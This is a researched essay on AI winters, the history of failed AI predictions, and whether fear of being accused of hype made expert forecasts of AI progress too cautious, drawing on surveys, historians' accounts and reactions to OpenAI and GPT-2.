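# AI winters, the fear of hype, and cautious expert forecasts of AI progress

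## What does the explanation claim, and what would have to be true?

More than once, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers overpromised and an AI winter followed. In an AI winter, funding and interest fall sharply because results have fallen short of expectations. Many researchers came to see bold predictions as a danger to their own reputations and to everyone's grants. One explanation of why experts underestimated AI progress in the 2010s and early 2020s is that they feared being accused of hype, and so published forecasts that were too cautious.

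A forecast about a mathematics contest suggests how large the error could be. The Putnam competition is a six-hour annual exam for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 when AI would perform as well as the best human entrants. The median answer was 33.8 years, or about 2050.

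It took nine and a half years. The organisers of the December 2025 contest let their official jury grade solutions from AI systems, and one system scored 86%, which would place it among the top three humans according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The best human score was 110 points out of 120 and the median was 2, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's automatic prover solved all twelve problems, eight of them within exam time, in a language that lets a computer check each step. Even allowing for the first system falling slightly short of the best student and the second needing extra hours, the forecast was off by more than two decades.

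### The terms

A forecast here ties a capability to a date or to a probability by some date. It is conservative if the date turns out too late or the probability too low. A median is the value with half of the answers below it and half above. The 33.8 years is the median of an averaged probability curve. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on a curve of probability against time, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%. So the respondents, as a group, gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by about 2050.

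The Putnam problems served here as a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Surveys also ask about a much broader milestone, human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues, who call it "high-level machine intelligence", say it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do, usually with no condition about cost. In the main series of researcher surveys, as AI Impacts lists them, the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. No machine yet meets the HLMI definition, so nobody can score those dates directly, but narrower milestones like the Putnam question make a test possible.

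The argument depends on two uses of "hype". The word means claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. People also use it to accuse anyone who predicts fast progress, whether or not the evidence supports the prediction.

The term "AI winter" doesn't specify how far funding has to fall. The forum essay *The prospect of an AI winter* defines one as a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, but acknowledges that this may be too inclusive, because investment could halve and then recover quickly.

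### The chain

Nobody has written a canonical version of the explanation. It turns up in scattered remarks by researchers, company founders and forecasters, in interviews and blog posts and comment threads, and the people making the remarks seldom spell out more than a step or two. Put together, the steps are these:

1. AI researchers made promises that the field failed to keep.
2. The field drew the lesson that over-optimism leads to disaster.
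3. Boldness therefore came to carry a penalty.
4. Experts published more cautious forecasts than they otherwise would have.
5. Those forecasts proved too low.

The broken promises and the lesson are both fairly well supported. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed several histories of the field for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts*. He found that after about 1973 few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility, in part because many had learned from the failure of earlier optimism. The phrase "AI winter" came from inside the field. At a panel in 1984, near the peak of a commercial boom, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that high expectations might end in disaster and urged colleagues to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

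The word "disciplining" fills a gap in the argument. A collapse in funding hurts the whole field, but one more excited prediction hardly changes the odds of a collapse, so that risk would give a researcher who cared only about their own career little reason to hold back. The argument therefore needs a penalty that falls on the individual, and colleagues are the obvious people to impose it. This arrangement is called reputational asymmetry, meaning that a forecaster loses more standing by predicting too much too soon than by predicting too little too late.

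Public warnings from the 2010s mostly concern harm to the field as a whole, rather than to individual researchers. In 2018, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* pointed to the dates that car companies had announced for self-driving vehicles: 2018 from Tesla's Elon Musk, 2019 from General Motors and 2021 from Ford. The dates looked increasingly wrong, and the article warned that the field might suffer because the companies had made them public. *AI Winter Sets In*, a Halloween piece from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the same fear as a sequence in which inflated promises fail, investors leave, funding dries up and research stalls. These pieces show that people worried about a winter, but not that any particular researcher lost standing by making a bold forecast, which the explanation also requires.

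The explanation also requires that the lesson reached the people who made the forecasts, and it may not have. The median respondent in the 2016 survey was six years into their career, so most had entered the field long after the troubles of the 1970s and 1980s. In a discussion that AIhub (2020) published, Steve Hanson of Rutgers University said people's memories typically go back two to five years, and the roboticist Oskar von Stryk had heard of PhD students asking why they should look back further than that. If personal memory made forecasters cautious, older researchers should also give later dates. Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict a respondent's HLMI date. One standard deviation of extra seniority went with a wait about 10% longer, but the standard error was larger than the effect.

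So if the winters shaped forecasts in 2016, they mostly did so second-hand, through teachers, reviewers and a general sense of what a serious person says. One result from the same survey loosely fits this. Respondents who had been undergraduates in North America gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 74 years, while those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave the same chance within 30. Teachers passing their caution on to students could produce such a gap, and American and British funders made some of the best-known cuts of the 1970s. But nothing in the survey ties the gap to the winters, and it shrinks to less than half a year on the narrower question of when AI could replace truck drivers.

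The explanation also assumes that experts were cautious, but some critics saw the opposite. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident* criticizes years of failed predictions about obsolete professions and imminent self-driving cars, and holds that many of the people making them sincerely believed them. Both views can be right if they describe different people. The explanation is about researchers who answer surveys or write measured reports, so exuberant company announcements don't refute it.

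The claim that forecasts were too low is easier to support for recent years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts but usually aren't AI specialists, expected the slowest progress, along with the general public. This is a problem for the explanation, because superforecasters have no AI grants to protect or AI colleagues to embarrass, yet their forecasts were further off than the insiders'. They may have taken their scepticism from the insiders' public statements, or something else may have kept everyone's forecasts low.

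### Three routes to a cautious record

"The fear of hype made forecasts too cautious" can mean at least three things, and the published numbers alone aren't enough to tell them apart. In an invented example, five researchers privately expect some capability in 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2080, so the median private forecast is 2045.

- Suppose the three with the earliest dates each add fifteen years before publishing. The record becomes 2045, 2050, 2060, 2060 and 2080, with a median of 2060.
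- Suppose instead that everyone is candid but the two boldest publish nothing. The record is 2045, 2060 and 2080, and the median is again 2060.
- Or suppose the field's past failures had already persuaded the three boldest to move their real expectations back by fifteen years. All five publish exactly what they think, and the median is 2060 once more.

Shading means stating a more cautious forecast than the one you privately hold. A possible example involves Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *5 Questions for Jack Clark*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog Clark's promise that in 2025 he and the company would be "more forthright" about their views, especially on speed. The promise suggests earlier reticence, but that could equally have meant saying little as giving later dates than they believed. Willison's comment is a small example of the pressure to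 avoid sounding like hype. He said he tends to ignore statements with so much "future-facing hype", especially from labs that are raising money, but made an exception because he respected Clark's newsletter.

If shading is common, the same people should give bolder answers in private or anonymously than under their own names. The Putnam forecast is weak evidence of shading because the 2016 survey was confidential. A respondent who expected success by 2030 had little to lose by saying so, though people who shade their forecasts in public may also do so in private. Shading also requires a private estimate, and many respondents may not have had a firm one. A third of them said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them a logically similar question, about the automation of all occupations, the date given a 50% chance was 122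 years away, compared with 45 for HLMI.

Under selective silence, each published forecast is honest, but people with bold views don't publish theirs, so the record looks more cautious than opinion is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example in an interview that ran in Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world*. He said he knew serious, prominent researchers "who say we only have five years" before superintelligent machines. He did not name them, so their view entered the record under his name, if at all.

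The writer Martin Ford met reluctance on a larger scale when he interviewed 23 leading AI figures for a book in 2018. He asked each for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. According to the publisher Packt's preview of the book, five declined to answer and most of the other 18 wanted their guesses kept anonymous. Only two went on record, the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks with 2200. The average guess was 2099, according to an extract in Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*, though several participants thought AGI possible within 20 years. Of those several, the named forecasts include only Kurzweil. But they also leave out the middle of the range, and they include the most cautious guess of all, Brooks's. Many of those who hesitated said they were simply uncertain. Silence makes the record look more cautious only if people with bold forecasts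 keep quiet more often than people with cautious ones, and Ford's poll can't show whether they did.

Muehlhauser suspects that in the 1950s and 1960s sceptics had less motive to write than optimists, which would instead make the early record look bolder than the field was. For 1971 to 1992, the collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of HLMI or something like it. Either hardly anyone had a date in mind, or those who did rarely chose to publish it.

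If this is right, people with bold views are missing from the published record. A poll of everyone, including those who never publish a forecast, should find those views. Each person should also say the same thing in public and in private.

Sincere caution means that forecasters believe their own cautious forecasts, whether they learned the caution from past failures or absorbed it from colleagues. Muehlhauser reports encountering the simplest form of this reasoning, which is that AI has been over-hyped repeatedly, so today's projections are probably over-optimistic too. Todd's account of his own errors shows that an honest forecaster can easily become cautious even without that history. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often put his numbers about halfway between the faster and slower trends, and they turned out too slow. Meanwhile, many readers had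 accused him of buying into the hype of AI company chiefs.

If researchers are sincerely cautious, their public and private forecasts should match. But insincere caution can become sincere over time. If senior researchers give more cautious forecasts in public than in private for long enough, their students will know only the public ones and may come to believe them. A later survey would then find no gap between public and private views, even though fear of ridicule originally produced the caution.

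Finding no gap between experts' private and public forecasts would also be consistent with the winters having had no effect. The main rival explanations are that experts neglected the growth in computing power, that they doubted neural networks on theoretical grounds, and that nobody could have foreseen the new training methods. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes one such doubt, the old assumption that people would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine by hand. A researcher who sincerely held that view would have badly underestimated language models, in private as much as in public. To distinguish this kind of mistake from caution learned from the winters, one has to check whether forecasters cited past failures among their reasons at the time.

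## What were the AI winters, and what did researchers learn from them?

A handful of the field's founders made the forecasts that later embarrassed AI researchers. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". They conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the bigger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Brooks points out in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that no computer of the time had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. Anyone who agreed that programming was the main obstacle could expect quick results, because better programs seemed to need only clever people and a few years.

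Muehlhauser gives two further reasons for the early optimism. Some researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Most also assumed that working out how people think would take only a few years.

### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date.

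In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser checked the original and found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, because they would have a comparative advantage there. He therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. The doubt is partly about cost, since Simon claimed only that machines would be technically able to do the work. That is still an enormous claim, and the historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes other lines from the same year that are harder to read as modest. His article in Communications of the ACM, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), includes a forecast that machines would match the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities "within the next decade".

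In 1959 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means some time between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an "explosion", in which machines would design better machines and take over scientific research. By 1970 his date for a machine far cleverer than any human was about 1994, give or take ten years. The targets differ a little, but his central date moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970.

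Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". People who retell the story often prefer a stronger prediction from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article in which Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius.

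Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, and later said Darrach had made it up. His denial alone doesn't prove much, since the quote embarrassed him, but other evidence also suggests that Darrach's article was unreliable. Darrach describes watching Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, look into one room after another and push a ramp up against a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that his team was switching computers throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". According to Daniel Crevier's history of the field, the robot could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

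Muehlhauser, who collected most of this evidence, had no copy of the long rebuttal that Minsky reportedly wrote, so what Minsky expected in 1970 remains uncertain. If Darrach invented the quotation he attributed to Minsky, one of AI's best-known failed predictions came from a journalist. Darrach's report that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years" is also uncertain.

### What everyone else expected

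Some prominent people disagreed with the founders at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

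Less famous researchers gave forecasts in a 1972 poll, which Michie (1973) reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The 67 respondents, British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

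The median answer in the Michie survey was 50 years. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost every later survey has given a shorter estimate, usually 30 to 40 years. The respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie barely described the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Still, researchers caught up in hype would be unlikely to have given such long estimates.

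The poll fits Muehlhauser's suspicion that the early sceptics wrote less than the optimists did. But it came a decade after Simon's forecasts, so people had time to change their minds, as Good did. The respondents also answered before the cuts of 1973. American machine translation had already lost its funding, but the British government had not yet withdrawn from AI and Congress had not yet restricted military research. Those cuts can't explain why so many respondents expected a wait of more than 50 years, but sixteen years of seeing hard problems remain unsolved would have been enough to.

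### The cuts of 1966 to 1973

Machine translation is the clearest case of funders withdrawing after a promise failed. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee chaired by Pierce, reported to its sponsors, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. The committee found that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled its translation projects.

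Looking back in 1973, Michie blamed the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. He borrowed an example from the AI researcher Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. "They" refers to the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second. A translator into French has to know which, because the French pronoun depends on gender. Grammar doesn't provide the answer, so the translator has to know something about councils and revolutions. Michie concluded that translating arbitrary texts required knowledge as broad as that of the people who wrote them.

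In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funding for neural network research also soon fell to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

The British funding cut is the one most often described as a punishment for hype. Brian Flowers, who headed the Science Research Council, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for a review. According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, it was meant to help the council decide on requests for money. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), Lighthill promised only to describe how the field looked "to a lay person after two months" with the literature. He approved of factory automation and of computers as a tool in psychology and neurology, but according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he was far more dismissive of "pure" research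 into artificial intelligence. By one account, the government then ended its support for AI at all but two universities.

But the historian Jon Agar later found in the archives that the council had strongly steered Lighthill toward the conclusion it expected. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. If so, the council had largely made up its mind before Lighthill began. Overpromising still did some of the damage. AI researchers had let narrow achievements pass for steps toward general intelligence, which made them vulnerable once a critic asked how the two were connected.

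Most AI funding in the United States came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA (later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It gave large sums to a few well-connected groups without competitive review or fixed deliverables. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work that had no direct military use. Legislators passed the law because they were worried, during the Vietnam War, about the military's power over university research, not because AI forecasts had failed.

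### Did the 1970s have a winter at all?

In "There Was No 'First AI Winter'," Haigh looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, well into the supposed winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print through the 1970s.

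These figures measure interest in AI, but a winter also involves a loss of funding. People can keep joining a society while the largest laboratories lose their grants, and Haigh, who calls his figures a first step, accepts that the best-known American sites probably suffered. But Nils Nilsson, who helped lead the Shakey project at one of those sites, supports him. Although the project lost its ARPA money, Nilsson described the years from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, remembered that its AI laboratory was growing explosively, but said that a few years later the problems had begun to look more difficult.

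If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, British AI, American machine translation and neural networks each had one in the 1970s, but the field as a whole did not. Haigh suggests that people remember the decade differently because researchers from the few elite laboratories, who had felt the change in military funding most, gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

### The boom in expert systems

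The next wave of enthusiasm was for commercial expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule behind it and asked the specialist for a correction. A prominent example was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Its first version used 480 rules to turn a customer's order into a working computer configuration. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

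Start-ups multiplied, and governments started their own AI projects. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

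Muehlhauser concluded, on mixed evidence, that the excitement was mostly about useful narrow products. A 1982 article in Fortune opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, then described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Outsiders sometimes confused narrow products with human-like intelligence. The AI researcher Roger Schank told of a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. The developer believed that an expert system already held everything a person knows and was "just like a person". When Schank said that nobody knew how to build that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

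### The 1984 panel

Schank told the story in 1984 on a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. AI Magazine printed the discussion under the same title (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale asked the audience to imagine the next five years going as badly as possible, though he thought this unlikely. In this scenario, the Pentagon's vehicles "fail to roll", the Japanese government gives up on computing, every start-up goes under, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Everybody hurriedly renames their research projects. McDermott said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", a phrase that echoes "nuclear winter".

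The panellists disagreed about how serious the danger was. Schank thought the press and the general public were irrelevant. He worried about big companies, which were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought government funding would probably continue.

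John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointment leads to cuts. Customers might be wrong about what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed or how often a finished system made mistakes. He argued that in each case they would learn from the disappointment and not take their money elsewhere. Someone in the audience objected that companies whose AI staff had read one book and taken one tutorial did have high expectations, and that the panel shouldn't dismiss them.

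Another questioner cited a precedent, saying that DARPA's research on understanding continuous speech, funded from 1970 to 1975, was seen as a failure and that severe cuts followed. Ohlander had not been there, but he had heard that the programme lost out to newer projects that people wanted to fund, and that most of the agency's AI work stayed intact. Even at the time, people in the same room disagreed about whether a broken promise had caused the cut.

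In the same transcript, Schank recalled that around 1974 his colleague Eugene Charniak kept telling him he was promising too much. Schank answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the panel. "I haven't done them." He now thought that even fifty years might not be enough. If reputational asymmetry holds, his overpromising should have hurt him somewhat, but the transcript shows only a private scolding and some public embarrassment. He still had a laboratory at Yale and had just founded a company.

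### The collapse

Most of Drew McDermott's worst case came true. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money toward high-performance numerical work. Budget cuts across the government contributed. Expert systems failed in the market because companies that bought them to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, and few firms could afford that. In July 1990 a Wall Street Journal headline, reproduced in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, reported "Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry.

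Haigh calls this the real AI winter and says it lasted two decades. By 2010 writers mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. The slump was not worldwide, since AI publications and funding both rose in South Korea through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Overselling alone does not explain the slump either. Relational databases also began as a bold and disputed idea, went through university prototypes and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time, but they became standard in business.

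The promises that failed in 1987 were mostly about products. Whether those failures should have changed anyone's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive is a separate question.

### What the veterans passed on

Crevier writes that older researchers gradually realised in the 1970s that their schedule had been far too fast, and that some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming when money returned in the early 1980s. Researchers had reason to be sensitive about the field's reputation. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

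Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that scarce funding had once pushed researchers to promise more rather than less, until they were "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that a new fad would raise romantic expectations and end in great disappointment, "as happened before".

In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take "five to 500 years". Minsky later adopted a version that ran from four to 400. A range that wide protects the forecaster because it is almost impossible to get wrong, but McCarthy seems to have meant it. He was giving the same range in private by 1972, and in a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he called theoretical progress "disappointingly slow" and compared the field to genetics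 before the discovery of DNA's structure. He wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme likely to produce it by a particular time. He seems to have changed his mind since founding Stanford's AI project ten years before the memo, when, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, his goal was to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

Others stopped giving dates, or at least left few on record. Of the three individual HLMI forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in the collection that Muehlhauser examined, two are by Moravec and the third is by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in hardware until it reached that level. Neither based his forecast on expert systems, which were making money at the time. People with ties to a circle of futurists assembled the collection, and Muehlhauser came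 across several forecasts they had missed, so the small number from those years is partly due to an incomplete search.

Some researchers dropped the field's name too. In 2005 John Markoff of the New York Times reported that computer scientists had avoided the label "artificial intelligence". The habit had started before the collapse. At the 1984 panel, Schank told a man from a large company that he would be more comfortable if the man spoke of smart programmers working on hard problems. The man then said that his team was managing expectations by moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems", and added, "We're trying to drop the term 'AI.'" Another audience member advised young researchers to call themselves computer scientists if the jobs dried up, and mathematicians if that failed.

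Researchers could easily rename their work, and some did so because they thought the old name was a liability, but others had different reasons. Brooks, who helped start two breakaway groups around 1990, says that researchers who shared a set of problems often set up their own journals and conferences so that people who knew the background could review their papers. He counts at least twenty or thirty such groups. Haigh says that neural network researchers worked under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" because the people who favoured hand-written symbolic rules had defined AI to exclude neural networks. A popular 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences.

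### A harsher memory

Researchers remembered a history that was in some ways harsher than the real one. When they recalled the field's early promises, they included a quotation that Minsky probably never gave and left out Shannon, Pierce and the 42% who expected to wait more than 50 years. When they recalled how the field was punished, they treated Lighthill's review as a general verdict on hype and conflated it with an American law that Congress passed for other reasons. Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that the idea of a winter from 1974 to 1980 comes more from online summaries, including Wikipedia's, than from scholarly history.

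The people at the 1984 panel had lived through the 1970s, but they used "AI winter" for something that had not happened yet. Ohlander listed a return to the conditions of four or five years earlier as one possible future, and Drew McDermott's scenario as a separate, worse one. Writers later extended the phrase to the 1970s.

An exaggerated memory of the AI winters could make researchers as cautious in their forecasts as an accurate one. A student who learned around 2000 that bold predictions had twice destroyed the field had good reason to avoid making any, whether or not the first collapse took place. The second collapse has not been exaggerated in this way. Researchers who were doctoral students in the late 1980s saw the funding disappear, and they were in mid-career and supervising their own students when neural networks began to succeed in the early 2010s.

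## What did it cost to sound too optimistic about AI in the 2010s?

Yann LeCun finished his doctorate in 1987, as the boom in expert systems was ending, and by 2015 he ran AI research at Facebook. Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* quotes part of an interview he gave that year to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. His least favourite description of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was that it works "just like the brain". He thought the comparison was dangerous because it made the technology seem magical and led people to make false claims. AI had gone through several winters, he said, "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver".

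LeCun was careful about his own vocabulary too. The interviewer noticed that he said "convolutional nets" without the word "neural", and "units" where others said "neurons". LeCun confirmed it and said his group made no claims of "neural relevance".

Accounts written at the time are the best evidence of what people lost by sounding too optimistic about AI. Founders' later stories are more dramatic but less reliable, because the founders had already succeeded when they told them, and having been doubted made their success look more impressive.

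### The norm in the words of the time

In the same interview, LeCun discussed the Singularity movement, whose followers expect machine intelligence to overtake ours and transform the world. He was doubtful on technical grounds, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth, so fast progress may still run into a limit. He then said that the futurist Ray Kurzweil "sells a lot of books this way" and had sold some fairly innovative products, but had, as far as he could tell, contributed nothing to the science of AI.

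Yann LeCun, the head of a leading laboratory, told a magazine read by engineers that Ray Kurzweil, a well-known forecaster, wasn't a serious scientist. The remark is evidence from the time of a small penalty for boldness. Kurzweil didn't need LeCun's approval because he had his own companies and readers, and one blog commenter defended him by pointing out that he had built a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s. A doctoral student would have had much more to lose from the same remark.

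Also in 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People often repeated the line to make such worries sound silly. Ng was talking about danger and gave no date for human-level AI, but the joke only works if such AI is very far away. He didn't object to the goal. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a later piece for his company's newsletter, he called AGI one of the grandest challenges of our time and recalled helping to organise a workshop on human-level AI nearly 17 years earlier. So a researcher could work toward human-level AI and remain respectable, but claims that it was close, or close enough to be dangerous, attracted jokes.

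By 2018 some people feared that the next winter had begun. Popular Science repeated LeCun's sentence about undelivered claims and concluded that only "calculated silence" and hard work could prevent a winter. This was a journalist's advice and doesn't show that researchers were following it. The article also gave a reason for pessimism about self-driving cars that was unrelated to reputation. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, contradicted company announcements on the basis of a calculation. For the cars to be safe enough by the early 2020s, human safety drivers would have to intervene at least 60% less often each year, but the actual reduction was about 20% in some years and less than 10% in others.

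### The launch of OpenAI

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Its launch statement, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*, described existing systems as "impressive but narrow". It said people would keep reducing their limits until, "in the extreme case", AI matched humans at virtually every intellectual task, but it gave no date for this.

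In *Sam Altman* (2023), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Altman said people had thought OpenAI's founders were "batshit insane" for announcing that they would work on AGI. He also said that an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory had privately messaged individual reporters to tell them that OpenAI's people weren't very good, that talk of AGI was ridiculous, and that reporters shouldn't pay attention to them.

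Articles from that week were much gentler. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) doubted that existing methods would reach even a toddler's intelligence, but said it would be interesting to see how the effort developed. Its reporter had just spent a week at the field's main conference and noticed that many researchers were starting to think about AI's long-term effects. Lashinsky's *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (2015), in Fortune, asked readers whether the idea of machines dominating humankind frightened them and answered, "Me neither." The AI company Cortical.io was ruder, suggesting in its blog post *A new flagship is born* (2015) that with so much "AI hype" about, it took a billion dollars to get the public's attention.

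These articles don't disprove Altman's story, since private messages to reporters would rarely appear in print. If his story is right, the penalty was being disparaged to reporters in private, and the person responsible may have had another motive. OpenAI was competing with the industrial laboratories for staff, and had just hired Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known young researchers in deep learning, from Google. A scientist at such a laboratory could have wanted to belittle a rival regardless of what it said about AGI.

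The hostility didn't keep money or eminent people away. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, republished in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015), funders had committed $1 billion, and the advisers included the academic researchers Pieter Abbeel and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Like Ng, Bengio seems to have had no objection to the goal.

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

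The best-documented case began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. Such a program is trained to predict the next word of a text, which lets it write text. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as the company's previous model, and it was trained on web pages collected through 45 million links. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the data and the training code. It said that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. Journalists had been given access to the model before the announcement.

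Many researchers reacted angrily to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response from academics who study language processing as mostly negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and the media shouldn't be covering it, and that OpenAI had kept it secret only to generate hype.

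Senior researchers were among the critics, and they used their own names. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. She told Axios for *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) that "we're still very far away from the risks". LeCun joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reproduces his tweet and one from the language researcher Matt Gardner, who wrote "Yes, they intentionally blew it up" and complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had.

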